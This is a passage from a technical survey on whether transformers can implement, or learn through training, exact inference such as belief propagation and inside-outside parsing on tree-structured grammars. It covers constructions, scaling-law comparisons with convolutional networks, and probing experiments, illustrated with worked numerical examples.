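Garnier-Brun and colleagues describe a transformer that could carry out belief propagation on a binary tree of known shape. With $v$ symbols and $L$ levels, the vector for each leaf, called a token, has four parts:

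- the upward belief of the leaf itself or, in later layers, of one of its ancestors ($v$ numbers);
- the upward belief of that node's sibling ($v$ numbers);
- a table used to build the message from the rest of the tree ($v^2$ numbers);
- the leaf's address, which records each left or right turn on the way down from the root as $-1$ or $+1$ ($L$ numbers).

In total, the construction needs $v^2 + 2v + L$ numbers per token. (Garnier-Brun and colleagues write $q$ for $v$ and $\ell$ for $L$.) Their experiments use four symbols and four levels, which would take 28 numbers, and their tokens have 128. That is enough for up to ten symbols. With 32 symbols, the construction would need over a thousand.

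Each layer moves the computation up one level. Its attention step fetches the belief of the sibling node, using only the addresses. Let $p_{i,t}$ be the $t$-th turn in the address of leaf $i$, and suppose the layer starts with beliefs about nodes $k$ levels above the leaves. The score between leaves $i$ and $j$ is then

$$\beta\left(\sum_{t=1}^{L-k-1} p_{i,t}\,p_{j,t} \;-\; p_{i,L-k}\,p_{j,L-k}\right),$$

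where $\beta$ is a large number. The score is highest when the two addresses agree on every turn down to the common parent and then differ, which means that $j$ lies below the sibling. Each deviation from this pattern lowers the score by $2\beta$. With sixteen leaves and $\beta = 4$ (after the usual scaling of the scores), a leaf in the first layer puts 99.87 per cent of its attention on its sibling. In higher layers, the attention spreads evenly over all the leaves below the sibling node. Their tokens all contain the same belief about that node, so the average equals that belief.

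The feedforward network then combines the two beliefs into the parent's belief by the joint update, using the last relevant turn in the address to decide which child comes first. This requires products, which a network can obtain from squares:

$$bc = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(b+c)^2 - b^2 - c^2\big].$$

ReLU units can approximate the squares. In general, the step takes on the order of $v^3$ units, or $v^2$ if each pair of symbols has only one possible parent.

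Sibling tokens compute the same belief about their parent, so after the last layer all sixteen tokens hold the same belief about the root. A convolutional classifier would store that belief once. The repetition is useful in masked prediction, because each token can also collect the evidence needed to predict its own leaf.

### Avoiding the downward pass

The two-pass algorithm needs $2L$ steps to infer a masked leaf, $L$ up and $L$ down. Garnier-Brun and colleagues do it in $L$ layers by reordering the multiplications.

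Consider the path from the root to the masked leaf. At each node on the path, the evidence from the other branch determines a $v \times v$ matrix,

$$T(a,h) = \sum_c \psi(a;h,c)\,\bar\nu(c),$$

where $a$ is the node's symbol, $h$ is the symbol of its child on the path and $\bar\nu$ is the upward belief of the other child. (If the path turns right, $h$ and $c$ change places in the rule.) Number these matrices from the leaf upwards. The message to the leaf is then proportional to

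$$p_0^{\top}\, T_L\, T_{L-1} \cdots T_1,$$

where $p_0$ contains the prior probabilities of the root's symbols.

The ordinary downward pass multiplies from the left, so it keeps only $v$ numbers at each step, but it cannot begin until the upward pass has reached the root. The transformer multiplies from the right. It can begin with $T_1$ as soon as it has the sibling's belief, and it multiplies by one more matrix in every layer, but it has to store a whole table until it reaches the root. With $2L$ layers, it would need to store only $v$ numbers.

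A small tree shows the steps. It has two levels, a uniform root and these rules at every level:

| Parent | Pairs it can generate |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1) with probability 0.7, (2,2) with probability 0.3 |
| 2 | (1,2) with probability 0.9, (2,1) with probability 0.1 |

The first of the four leaves is masked, and the other three are 2, 1 and 1.

In the first layer, the masked leaf's token fetches the belief of its sibling, which is certainly a 2. The feedforward network then fills in the table. If the parent is 1, the pair must be (2,2), with probability 0.3. If the parent is 2, it must be (1,2), with probability 0.9. So

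$$T_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.3 \\ 0.9 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

where rows stand for the parent's symbol and columns for the leaf's. Meanwhile, the tokens of the third and fourth leaves both compute that their own parent is a 1, since only 1 can generate (1,1).

In the second layer, the masked leaf's token attends equally to the third and fourth leaves and obtains this belief. Given that the right parent is 1, root value 1 needs a left parent of 1, with probability 0.7, and root value 2 needs a left parent of 2, with probability 0.1. The new table is

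$$T_2T_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.3 \\ 0.9 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.21 \\ 0.09 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The root is uniform, so the token adds the two rows to get 0.09 for symbol 1 and 0.21 for symbol 2. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a probability of 0.7 that the masked leaf is a 2. Using only the leaf's sibling would have given a probability of 0.57. The two-pass algorithm also returns 0.7, but it multiplies by $T_2$ first.

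To output these probabilities through a softmax, the last layer would also have to take their logarithms.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues argue that suitable weights exist, and say that the construction is not an exact account of what their trained networks compute. In the construction, symbols and addresses have separate places in the token, and attention does not depend on the symbols. The trained networks add the position code to the symbol's vector, so the two share the same 128 numbers, and attention can depend on both. The argument also has no error bound like Mei's. It relies on the general fact that a wide enough two-layer network can approximate the update.

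### Sentences whose tree is unknown

The addresses in this construction assume a fixed tree. For a sentence, the network also has to consider every possible grouping of its words, as the inside-outside algorithm does. In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) construct a transformer that runs this algorithm for any grammar whose rules each generate either two symbols or one word.

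For a sentence of $d$ words, the token at a word stores the probabilities of all the spans that start or end there. A span is a sequence of neighbouring words that might form a phrase. The layers work through the spans from short to long. Each grammar symbol has its own attention head, and the attention score itself does the main calculation. For symbol $A$ and the span from word $i$ to word $j$, the score is

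$$\sum_{B,C}\sum_{k} \psi(A;B,C)\;\alpha(B,i,k)\;\alpha(C,k+1,j),$$

where $\alpha(B,i,k)$ is the probability that $B$ generates words $i$ to $k$. The token at word $i$ contains the first of the two $\alpha$ factors for every split $k$, and the token at word $j$ contains the second, so one comparison of the two tokens covers all the splits. This only works because Zhao and colleagues replace the softmax in the attention step with a ReLU, which leaves the size of the score intact. About half the layers compute these inside probabilities, and the rest compute the evidence from outside each span.

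For a sentence of $d$ words and a grammar with $N$ symbols, the construction takes $2d-1$ layers, $N$ heads per layer and $2Nd+1$ numbers per token. With four grammar symbols, a sixteen-word sentence would need 31 layers and 129 numbers per token. On a balanced tree of known shape, spans double in length from one level to the next. If the shape is unknown, a ten-word phrase might consist of one word and a nine-word phrase, so the network has to complete all the nine-word spans first.

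For English the numbers are much larger. A grammar that Zhao and colleagues took from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed sentences, has about 1,600 symbols, and the treebank's average sentence has about 25 words. The exact algorithm would need roughly 50 layers, 1,600 heads and 80,000 numbers per token. BERT, a widely used language model trained by masked prediction, has 12 layers, 12 heads and 768 numbers per token.

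Zhao and colleagues therefore propose an approximate version. It tracks only the 20 most frequent phrase symbols and 45 symbols that stand directly above words, and it compresses the phrase probabilities so that 15 heads are enough. Accuracy falls moderately, with the F1 score for recovering a sentence's phrases, which combines the share of proposed phrases that are right with the share of true phrases found, dropping from 78.8 to 71.3 per cent. A baseline that always groups words to the right scores below 40 per cent. The perplexity of masked prediction, roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty, rises from 50.8 to 55.5.

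These reductions bring the number of heads close to BERT's, but the approximate version still needs many more layers. It takes $2d+1$ layers, or 51 for a sentence of 25 words, so a twelve-layer network could process only five words this way. Zhao and colleagues call their results "existential", but they also prove that the exact algorithm reaches the lowest possible loss in masked prediction on text generated by the grammar. Training on such text should therefore push a network toward approximating the algorithm's results, whether or not it uses the same steps.

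Much less depth is enough for the simpler task of deciding whether a grammar can generate a given string at all. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) studies this task using networks that repeat a block of layers a number of times that grows with $\log d$. Blank tokens appended to the input provide working space.

The method can cut a parse tree at any internal node, rather than building phrases from short to long. Each cut leaves a smaller subtree and a tree with a hole where that subtree was. Every tree has a node where a cut leaves reasonably balanced parts, so the number of successive cuts grows only logarithmically. Because the right place to cut is not known in advance, the network has to try all possibilities in parallel. A tree with a hole has two outer and two inner boundaries, which gives about $d^4$ cases. Each can be cut at about $d^2$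 spans, for a total of about $d^6$, which matches the number of blank tokens in the result of Jerad and colleagues.

The table in the construction for known trees also describes a tree with a hole. Each entry is the probability that an ancestor with symbol $a$ generates the visible leaves below it and symbol $b$ at the masked leaf. In both cases, the network can process the part around the hole before determining what fills it.

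| Construction | Shape of the tree | Result | Layers or repetitions | Other resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garnier-Brun and colleagues | known, balanced | marginal of every leaf | $\log_2 d$ | 1 head, $v^2+2v+\log_2 d$ numbers per token |
| Zhao and colleagues, exact | unknown | probability of every span | $2d-1$ | $N$ heads, $2Nd+1$ numbers per token |
| Zhao and colleagues, approximate | unknown, English grammar | approximate probabilities | $2d+1$ | 15 heads, $275+40d$ numbers per token |
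| Jerad and colleagues, any grammar | unknown | yes or no | order $\log d$ | order $d^6$ blank tokens |
| Jerad and colleagues, unambiguous grammar | unknown | yes or no | order $\log^2 d$ | order $d^3$ blank tokens |

For 25 words, $d^6$ is about 244 million and $d^3$ is 15,625, before constant factors. If a grammar is unambiguous, meaning that no string has more than one parse tree, and each rule generates at most one further grammar symbol, then order $d^2$ blank tokens and $\log d$ repetitions are enough.

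This method would be hard to adapt to compute marginals. To decide whether a parse exists, the network combines the possible cuts with a logical OR, so finding one tree through several cuts does not change the answer. Replacing the OR with a sum of probabilities would count that tree several times. The results also assume an idealised form of attention that averages only the positions with the highest score.

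Jerad and colleagues point out that transformers with a fixed number of layers are in $\mathrm{TC}^0$, so the earlier limits on threshold circuits apply to them. If $\mathrm{TC}^0 \ne \mathrm{NC}^1$, these transformers cannot recognise even all regular languages, which are simpler than languages that need a tree-building grammar.

### A claim about all weights

In the preprint *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, Coppola (2026) makes the much broader claim that any transformer that uses the sigmoid function in its feedforward networks performs one round of loopy belief propagation per layer, whatever its weights. Loopy belief propagation runs the algorithm on a graph that may have loops, so its results are not guaranteed to be exact.

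The graph in this claim is an "implicit factor graph" that Coppola derives from the network itself. It has one node for each position and an edge wherever one position attends to another, and the attention weight sets the edge's strength. The feedforward weights supply the factors that combine the incoming beliefs. Coppola calls the proof "definitional" because the graph's update rule is the same computation that the network performs.

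Coppola anticipates the objection that this is trivial and replies that nobody designed transformers to do belief propagation, yet attention gathers the neighbours' beliefs and the feedforward network combines them, just as in the algorithm. The steps do come in the same order, but belief propagation is useful because it computes the marginals of a model specified beforehand. Coppola's graph depends on the attention weights, which change with the input and from layer to layer, so there is no fixed model against which to check the network's marginals. A network with random weights satisfies the theorem just as a trained one does. The graph for sixteen leaves also has only sixteen nodes, none of which represents any of the tree's fifteen hidden symbols.

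If two positions each add the other's log-odds to their own in every layer, and both start with a belief of 0.6, they reach 0.96 after three layers without any new evidence. Pearl separated upward from downward messages to prevent this feedback, but under the theorem, the network still counts as an example of belief propagation.

The match between the steps is also less exact than Coppola suggests. His update is

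$$\sigma\big(w_0\,\mathrm{logit}(m_0) + w_1\,\mathrm{logit}(m_1) + b\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $m_0$ and $m_1$ are two beliefs, and $\mathrm{logit}$ converts a belief into log-odds. An ordinary sigmoid unit skips this conversion and adds the numbers it receives. With $w_0 = w_1 = 1$ and $b = 0$, two uninformative beliefs of 0.5 should give 0.5, but the ordinary unit returns $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. If the tokens contained log-odds instead, the first layer would work, but it would output a probability, and the next layer would have the same problem.

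Coppola reports that Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, verified the theorem. This is good evidence that the theorem follows from its definitions, but the problem is the definitions themselves. The theorem also does not cover the transformers of Garnier-Brun and colleagues, which use ReLU. Coppola describes ReLU as compatible with the probabilistic interpretation but not as an exact match.

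The preprint's construction for a graph that the user declares in advance is more informative. Each token represents one node and stores the indices of its neighbours. Two attention heads use these indices to fetch the beliefs of two neighbours, much as addresses guide attention in the construction for known trees. The feedforward network then adds the log-odds. As written, this update does not include the factor table, which describes how two variables are related. Coppola starts all beliefs at 0.5, where the log-odds are zero, so adding them changes nothing. The exact answers for one of his test graphs are 0.73 and 0.44. A complete version would first have to pass each message through the table, as the function $f_i$ does in Mei's network.

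### What the missing tree costs in data

Suitable weights can exist for both architectures but be harder to find in one of them. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) compares how quickly convolutional networks and transformers improve with more data from the Random Hierarchy Model.

The networks had to predict the last leaf of a string from the others. The trees had four levels, and each parent had two children, so each string had 16 leaves. The convolutional network had one layer per level, with patches that each covered a pair of siblings. The transformer had four attention layers with 16 heads each and no feedforward networks. Both received 128 new strings per training step, so the amount of data is proportional to the number of steps.

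A network can improve in stages by using more of the string. If it makes the best use of the last $2^\ell$ positions, the gap between its loss and the lowest possible loss shrinks roughly like $f^\ell$, where $f$ is the fraction of pairs that can occur. To use a distant part of the string efficiently, it has to recognise which pairs are synonyms, which it can do from their correlations with the last leaf. These weaken with distance in the tree, and each link between the pair's parent and the last leaf multiplies the number of examples needed to detect the correlations by $m$, the number of synonyms.

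From the parent of the nearest pair, the path to the last leaf goes up one link and down two. For a leaf pair one level further away, it goes up two and down three, so every further level adds two links. But a learner that already knows the parents of these leaves can look at pairs of parents instead. The path from their own parent goes up one link and down three, which is four links instead of five, and every further level adds only one. For $\ell = 1, 2, \dots$, the number of examples needed to use the last $2^{\ell+1}$ positions is on the order of

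$$\frac{v\,m^{2\ell+1}}{1-f} \quad\text{with leaf pairs, and}\quad \frac{v\,m^{\ell+2}}{1-f} \quad\text{with latent symbols.}$$

For 24 symbols and six synonyms, one of the settings in the experiments, this gives the following numbers:

| Part of the string used | Examples needed with leaf pairs | Examples needed with latent symbols |
|---|---|---|
| last 4 positions | 6,912 | 6,912 |
| last 8 positions | 248,832 | 41,472 |
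| all 16 positions | 8,957,952 | 248,832 |

Cagnetta and colleagues predict that transformers follow the first formula and convolutional networks the second. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so once it can group synonyms in the nearest pair, it can group them throughout the string. It can then use the latent symbols to learn the next level.

Combining these formulas with the shrinking loss gives a prediction for the learning curves. After $P$ examples, the excess loss should be proportional to

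$$P^{\log f/\log m} \;\text{ for convolutional networks and }\; P^{\log f/(2\log m)} \;\text{ for transformers.}$$

With 16 symbols and four synonyms, $f$ is one quarter and the exponents are $-1$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. Reducing the excess loss by a factor of 100 would then require 100 times as much data for the convolutional network and 10,000 times as much for the transformer.

The measured curves agreed with these predictions for several values of $v$ and $m$, but a tree with four levels has only four stages, so the experiments test the exponents over a short range. Cagnetta and colleagues also ruled out the training method as the cause of the difference between the networks. They had trained the convolutional network with plain gradient descent and the transformer with a variant called Adam. When they trained a transformer with plain gradient descent instead, it learned more slowly by a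 constant factor, but the exponent was the same as with Adam.

Another control separated the two ways a convolutional network matches the tree, its patches and its weight sharing. A locally connected network reads the same patches but has different weights at each position. It performed as well as the convolutional network for the first two stages and then fell behind, and the rest of its curve had the same shape as the transformer's. So the better exponent seems to come from sharing weights across positions rather than from correct patches alone.

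Although transformers also use the same weight matrices at every position, they probably have this disadvantage because they must still learn from the position codes which leaves to combine. A transformer that has learned to pair the thirteenth leaf with the fourteenth would not automatically pair the first with the second. The construction for known trees avoids this problem because its addresses follow the same pattern everywhere. Position codes that contained such addresses might therefore reduce the transformer's disadvantage, which would be easy to test.

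The transformers in this comparison also lacked the feedforward networks that multiply beliefs in that construction, so the exponents may not apply to complete transformers. The convolutional networks were given the correct boundaries, which was an advantage. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that attention might do better when the shape of the tree varies. Parley and colleagues found similar growth rates for the two architectures on varying trees, which gives this some support, although their task was to classify whole strings.

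## What trained transformers compute

The constructions show that a transformer could carry out belief propagation, but not that training produces one that does. To test whether it does, Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained transformers on data from their log-normal tree model and compared the results with exact inference. Their main tool is filtering, which removes the upper levels of the hierarchy from the data.

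### One exact algorithm for each level of filtering

Filtering at level $k$, counted from the root, replaces all the rules above that level. The model draws each of the $2^k$ nodes at level $k$ directly from the root's symbol, independently of the others. Below that level, the usual joint rules still generate pairs of children. In a tree with four levels, the sixteen leaves form $2^k$ blocks of $2^{4-k}$ leaves, and the blocks are independent given the root. Setting $k = 0$ gives the full tree, and at $k = 4$ all the leaves are independent given the root.

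The independent draws keep each node's own probabilities the same as in the full tree. Let $M^L(a,b)$ be the probability that the left child of a node with symbol $a$ has symbol $b$, and let $M^R$ be the same for the right child. If one reaches a node by going left and then right from a root with symbol $a$, the node has symbol $b$ with probability

$$\sum_c M^L(a,c)\,M^R(c,b).$$

Filtering removes the dependence between nodes at level $k$, but no single node becomes more or less predictable from the root.

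Each filtered model is still a tree, so it has its own exact version of belief propagation, which Garnier-Brun and colleagues call $\mathrm{BP}_k$. These versions can disagree sharply about the same string. The two-level tree used earlier gives an example. In that tree, symbol 1 generates (1,1) with probability 0.7 and (2,2) with probability 0.3, and symbol 2 generates (1,2) with probability 0.9 and (2,1) with probability 0.1. The first leaf is masked and the others are 2, 1 and 1.

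| Algorithm | Dependence it takes into account | Probability that the masked leaf is a 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{BP}_2$ | each leaf on the root | 0.25 |
| $\mathrm{BP}_1$ | also between leaves with the same parent | 0.47 |
| $\mathrm{BP}_0$ | also between the two parents | 0.70 |

If a network trained on full trees gave 0.47 here, we could infer that it had learned the bottom rules but not how the two halves of the string depend on each other. Comparing a network's output with that of each $\mathrm{BP}_k$ therefore indicates how much of the tree the network uses.

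In the main experiments, strings had sixteen leaves and four possible symbols, and the transformers had four layers with one attention head each. Garnier-Brun and colleagues used up to 131,072 labelled strings for classification on full trees. For masked prediction, they used up to 262,144 unlabelled strings and hid one randomly chosen leaf at a time. These training sets contained only a small fraction of the $4^{16}$ strings (about 4.3 billion), all of which can occur in this model because every pair of symbols has a parent, though many are very unlikely.

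### How closely the outputs match

With enough data, the transformers reached the accuracy of the matching exact algorithm at every level of filtering. This means little for root classification on full trees because the leaves determine the root, which is no longer true at $k \ge 1$. Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that the transformers needed notably more data at intermediate levels of filtering than on the full tree, even though the filtered hierarchies have fewer levels. They attribute this partly to the need to weigh the alternatives correctly.

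Compared string by string, the transformers' full list of output probabilities closely matched the exact marginals. They matched in both classification, including on filtered data with uncertain labels, and masked prediction, where the answer is uncertain even with the full tree. This is the most direct evidence that trained networks learn the probabilities that belief propagation computes.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues call the match on uncertain labels "highly non-trivial", since each training example gives only one symbol, not the true probabilities. But cross-entropy, the training loss, rewards calibration. The harder part is achieving calibration with a finite training set. The masked-prediction networks were trained for about a thousand passes over theirs, so they had ample opportunity to memorise individual answers and become overconfident.

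Two further tests used strings unlike the training data. In one, all strings were equally likely, so most were very improbable under the tree model. The outputs still correlated strongly with the exact marginals but matched them less closely.

In the other, Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained networks at one level of filtering and tested them at another. A network trained to classify filtered strings did worse on full trees than the best classifier for those trees. It was as accurate as the $\mathrm{BP}_k$ that matched its training data, which also wrongly treats the new strings as filtered. Networks trained on full trees were likewise as accurate as $\mathrm{BP}_0$ on filtered strings, in both classification and masked prediction.

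These shared failures suggest that the network does not rely on a shortcut, since one that did would probably fail differently. They do not identify its algorithm, because $\mathrm{BP}_k$ returns the correct probabilities for data filtered at level $k$, and any network that had learned those probabilities for all strings would make the same mistakes, however it computed them. The string-by-string comparison matters more than equal accuracy, because two equally accurate predictors could make different errors on individual strings.

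Garnier-Brun and colleagues used one randomly drawn rule table for all their main results. They repeated the classification experiments on three others and saw similar behaviour, although some tables were clearly harder to learn. Studies in this area commonly use few grammars. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) uses belief propagation to calculate the lowest possible loss for a transformer that predicts each next symbol of a Random Hierarchy Model string. It relies on a single grammar and a single training run.

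### Longer-range structure comes later

Since each $\mathrm{BP}_k$ covers a different part of the hierarchy, comparing a network's predictions with each one can also track how the network changes during training. On full trees, the predictions were at first closest to $\mathrm{BP}_4$, which links each leaf only to the root. They then moved towards $\mathrm{BP}_3$, $\mathrm{BP}_2$, $\mathrm{BP}_1$ and finally $\mathrm{BP}_0$. In the small example above, the estimate for the masked leaf would rise from 0.25 through 0.47 to 0.70.

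Accuracy on filtered strings showed the same progression. As a classifier trained on full trees began to use short-range correlations, its accuracy rose on every test set. Later, its accuracy on the most filtered strings fell to that of $\mathrm{BP}_0$, because the network had started to rely on long-range correlations that those strings lack. Masked prediction gave cleaner steps but took about a hundred times as many passes through the data. Without a label from the top of the tree, the network has to learn the long-range structure from weak correlations between leaves.

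The order fits earlier results on the Random Hierarchy Model, where distant parts of a string also take more examples to use, but it is not universal. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) reports that transformers learn sparse grammars in a single step and dense grammars level by level, with longer plateaus between stages as the vocabulary grows. In preliminary tests, one attention layer was enough for very sparse grammars. Learning in stages therefore depends on the statistics of the data, and a network that does not learn in stages may still end up with the right probabilities.

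### Attention maps and probes

Garnier-Brun and colleagues averaged the trained networks' attention weights over 10,000 strings to see how the networks combine the leaves. After masked-prediction training at $k = 4$, where the leaves have no common ancestor below the root, attention was nearly uniform. At $k = 3$ it concentrated on neighbouring pairs, and as $k$ decreased the blocks grew to roughly the $2^{4-k}$ leaves that are still linked in the filtered data. The hierarchy was clearest for the full tree, with different layers attending over different distances.

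We would expect this pattern if each layer fetched evidence from the next larger sibling branch, as in the explicit construction. However, an average map cannot show what the network does with the vectors it fetches. The networks trained to classify had less regular maps. They produce their answer from all sixteen tokens together, and Garnier-Brun and colleagues point out that this leaves many ways to distribute the computation across positions and layers.

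Probes give more direct access to the contents of a layer. A probe is a small network trained to predict a chosen quantity from the vectors inside a trained network, whose own weights stay fixed. The probes had 64 hidden units and were trained on 16,384 labelled strings to predict a leaf's ancestors from the vector for that leaf's token alone. After the first layer they predicted the parent accurately, after the second also the grandparent, and so on up the tree. Accuracy dropped for ancestors above the level that matched the layer.

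A powerful probe could in principle work out the ancestors itself. But a single token contains information about distant leaves only if attention has brought it there, and all the layers faced equally powerful probes. Two controls support this reading:

- Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained the probes on only the first and last positions and tested them on all sixteen. Accuracy fell somewhat, but ancestors still became readable in the same order.
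- In networks trained on filtered data, the probes could name only the ancestors in the part of the tree that filtering had left intact.

Networks that had first learned masked prediction needed many fewer labelled strings to learn to classify the root, even when their existing weights stayed frozen. The probes help to explain why. If the tokens already encode their ancestors, the network has computed most of what it needs to classify the root before it sees a label.

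Three-layer transformers classified strings from the four-level tree almost as well as four-layer ones, so the agreement between layers and levels is less significant than it looks. A group of four leaves has only $4^4 = 256$ possible contents, and each layer's feedforward network has 2,048 hidden units, so one layer can plausibly process two levels. Four-layer networks may process one level per layer because that solution is the easiest to learn. Garnier-Brun and colleagues report the three-layer comparison only for classification, so it's unclear whether masked prediction, where the answer is read from a single token, would need the fourth layer more.

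### Earlier studies of parsing

Researchers had already looked for exact inference in transformers trained on grammars whose trees vary in shape. Zhao and colleagues trained RoBERTa-type networks (a variant of BERT) to predict masked words in text generated from a grammar fitted to English. They chose generated text so that a probe could not use the meaning of a sentence to guess its structure. The table gives the scores of their two-layer probes. The last two columns are correlations with the probability, computed by the inside-outside algorithm, that a span forms a phrase.

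| Trained network | F1 score for recovered phrases | Correlation, spans of 2 words | Correlation, spans of 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 73.7% | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 3 layers | 72.6% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 1 layer | 64.8% | 0.88 | 0.68 |

The exact algorithm reaches an F1 score of 81.6 per cent on the same text, and probes on the input vectors, before the first layer, score below 41 per cent. The networks build up information about phrases.

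Trained transformers are unlikely to follow the steps of Zhao and colleagues' construction, which needs about 50 layers for a sentence of average length. A three-layer network scored almost as well as a twelve-layer one, and a one-layer network reached most of that score. A far shorter computation, such as recognising common local patterns, must therefore be enough to produce much of what the probes recover.

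Zhao and colleagues also tested how much the probes could learn by themselves, by training them to predict a label assigned to each word at random. From the last layer, the two-layer probe predicted 69 per cent of these labels correctly, compared with 78 per cent on a real task about the shape of the tree. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums, scored 61 per cent on the random labels and 80 per cent on the real task. The linear probe's success is better evidence about the network because it had less capacity to learn arbitrary labels.

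Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used much longer and more ambiguous strings. Their main grammars have three symbols per level and generate strings of up to 729 symbols. They trained GPT-2, a transformer in which each position can attend only to earlier ones, to predict the next symbol. Linear probes recovered the latent symbols almost perfectly from its hidden vectors. Positions often attended to the ends of phrases, as expected of a method that joins finished phrases into longer ones. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the network learns something like dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes inside-outside.

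One comparison makes the role of attention less certain. A transformer whose attention weights were fixed in advance as plain averages over earlier positions, so that it could not choose where to attend, came closer to the true distribution than standard GPT-2 on the hardest grammar tested, with a divergence of 0.0011 against 0.0046. The best version, which used attention based on relative positions, reached 0.0004. Since a network that cannot direct its attention to phrase boundaries can match the distribution this well, close outputs alone do not show that a transformer performs inference by attending to those boundaries.

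Allen-Zhu and Li found that encoder models such as BERT, in which every position can attend to all others, did worse than GPT-2 on their deeply nested grammars. Garnier-Brun and colleagues later got nearly exact results from encoders, but on short strings with a fixed tree.

*Approximating CKY with Transformers* (Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman, 2023) reported the weakest results, on a different task. It trained transformers to output the single most probable parse tree, which the CKY algorithm finds exactly. On random grammars with 20 phrase symbols and between 100 and 800 rules, the transformers did worse as ambiguity increased. In preliminary tests on these grammars, starting from a pretrained model such as BERT did not help.

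This need not contradict the calibrated outputs on fixed trees. Suppose one tree has probability 0.41 and another 0.40. A small error in either probability can reverse their order and produce the wrong tree, but it would hardly change a prediction that averages over both. High ambiguity creates many such near-ties, and the networks also had to handle trees of unknown shape.

### Which layers do what when the tree varies

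More recent studies examine how the computation is spread over the layers. *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2026) reports that transformers trained on next-symbol prediction accurately match the distribution that the grammar produces. Probes found information about local patterns in the early layers and a compact summary of the wider context in later ones. Zhou and colleagues also construct a transformer that parses strings from binary grammars and whose number of layers grows logarithmically with string length. They find that trained networks closely resemble this construction in both predictions and internal vectors.

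Parley notes that those experiments used a fixed tree, and instead studies the varying-tree Random Hierarchy Model, where each node can generate a pair or a triple. His GPT-2-style networks learned to predict the last leaf of a string from all the others. The grammar had three levels and eight symbols, and used a quarter of all possible pairs and triples. Parley tested the networks on strings generated entirely by triples, which have 27 leaves. Only about one training string in 8,000 has this shape, so a network could not do well on the test by learning each common shape separately.

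The loss fell in stages. Parley calculated what it should be at each stage if the network used only certain information about the tree. His formulas give the following values for this grammar:

| Information used | Loss | Equivalent number of equally likely symbols |
|---|---|---|
| last two visible leaves, whether or not they belong to a triple | 1.21 | 3.4 |
| the same leaves, known to belong to a triple | 0.69 | 2.0 |
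| rules of the bottom two levels | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| rules of all three levels | 0.26 | 1.3 |

At first the network cannot determine whether the hidden leaf completes a triple or a pair that happens to follow the end of another branch. Each explanation allows about two symbols, so there are about four candidates, or fewer when the two sets overlap. In the next stage the network detects that the three leaves before the last group also form a triple. Two legal triples in a row rarely arise by chance, so the network can rule out the pair.

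The measured loss plateaued near the calculated values. This match identifies what the network's predictions take into account at each stage, which is more specific than finding that local structure is learned first. At the last stage, the loss approached its lowest possible value, which requires well-calibrated probabilities on average.

Parley then used linear probes to look for three latent symbols, each at the position where its branch ends. Each symbol became readable at the stage of training that required it. The most abstract one, the root's first child, covers nine leaves. Probes could read it from about the middle layer onwards in both six-layer and twelve-layer networks. The layer where it becomes readable therefore depends on the network's depth as well as on the tree.

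Other probes were trained to predict the hidden leaf from the token at the last position. Their loss kept falling through the second half of the network. Parley interprets this as the two halves of the inside-outside algorithm, with the first half assembling the latent symbols and the second applying evidence from the rest of the string to the prediction. Early in training, when the network used only nearby leaves, the prediction was complete after the first few layers.

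Networks trained on strings of one known shape were organised differently. In a network with three layers for three levels, the best prediction using $k$ levels of rules could already be read out after layer $k$, and the computation had no separate second half. This resembles the construction for known trees, which also has no downward pass.

On varying trees, three-layer networks did not reach the lowest loss, even after Parley widened them, tried different training settings and ran about ten million steps. He conjectures that four layers are the minimum, but three-layer weights that reach the lowest loss may exist even though training didn't find them. Six-layer networks trained better and more reliably, and twelve layers were no better than six. One upward and one downward pass over three levels also takes six steps, which supports his interpretation.

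Parley's grammar also leaves little uncertainty to represent. With only a quarter of the groups in use, someone who knows all the rules can usually determine the one correct tree. A network could therefore discard the impossible groupings and assign one symbol to each node, without storing probabilities for the latent symbols. His probes would give the same results for such a parser, because they predict the correct symbols and not the inside-outside probabilities. With more than about three eighths of the groups in use, several complete trees become plausible for one string. Probing for those probabilities in that setting would test the interpretation better.

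### From matching outputs to an algorithm

Garnier-Brun and colleagues describe their results as evidence that transformers implement a close approximation of exact inference. This is well supported for the input-output function on small fixed trees, but other calculations, such as summing over all assignments of latent symbols, would give the same outputs.

The probes show that intermediate layers contain information about whole branches, which narrows down what the transformers compute. But a probe can detect information that the network never uses, perhaps because it is a by-product of some other computation. Also, the probes in both main studies test for the correct latent symbol, whereas a message in belief propagation is a list of probabilities.

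One can close these gaps by changing the vectors inside a running network and checking whether the output changes as belief propagation predicts. Suppose a two-layer transformer has learned masked prediction on the small tree above and gives the correct probability of 0.70 that the first leaf is a 2. If it works like the explicit construction, the tokens of the third and fourth leaves each contain a belief about their parent after the first layer. The table shows what belief propagation predicts if one replaces those two tokens after the first layer with tokens from another run, or prevents the masked leaf from attending to them in the second layer.

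| Change after the first layer | Predicted probability of a 2 |
|---|---|
| none | 0.70 |
| tokens from a string that ends in (2,2), which has the same parent | 0.70 |
| tokens from a string that ends in (1,2), which has the other parent | 0.50 |
| tokens from a run on the same string with the third leaf masked | 0.66 |
| no attention to either token | 0.57 |

In the second row, the leaves change but their parent does not, which tests whether the network passes on only the parent's symbol. The third row tests whether the network uses that symbol at all. If the output stayed at 0.70 in that row, the probes would have found information that has no effect on the prediction, at least by this route.

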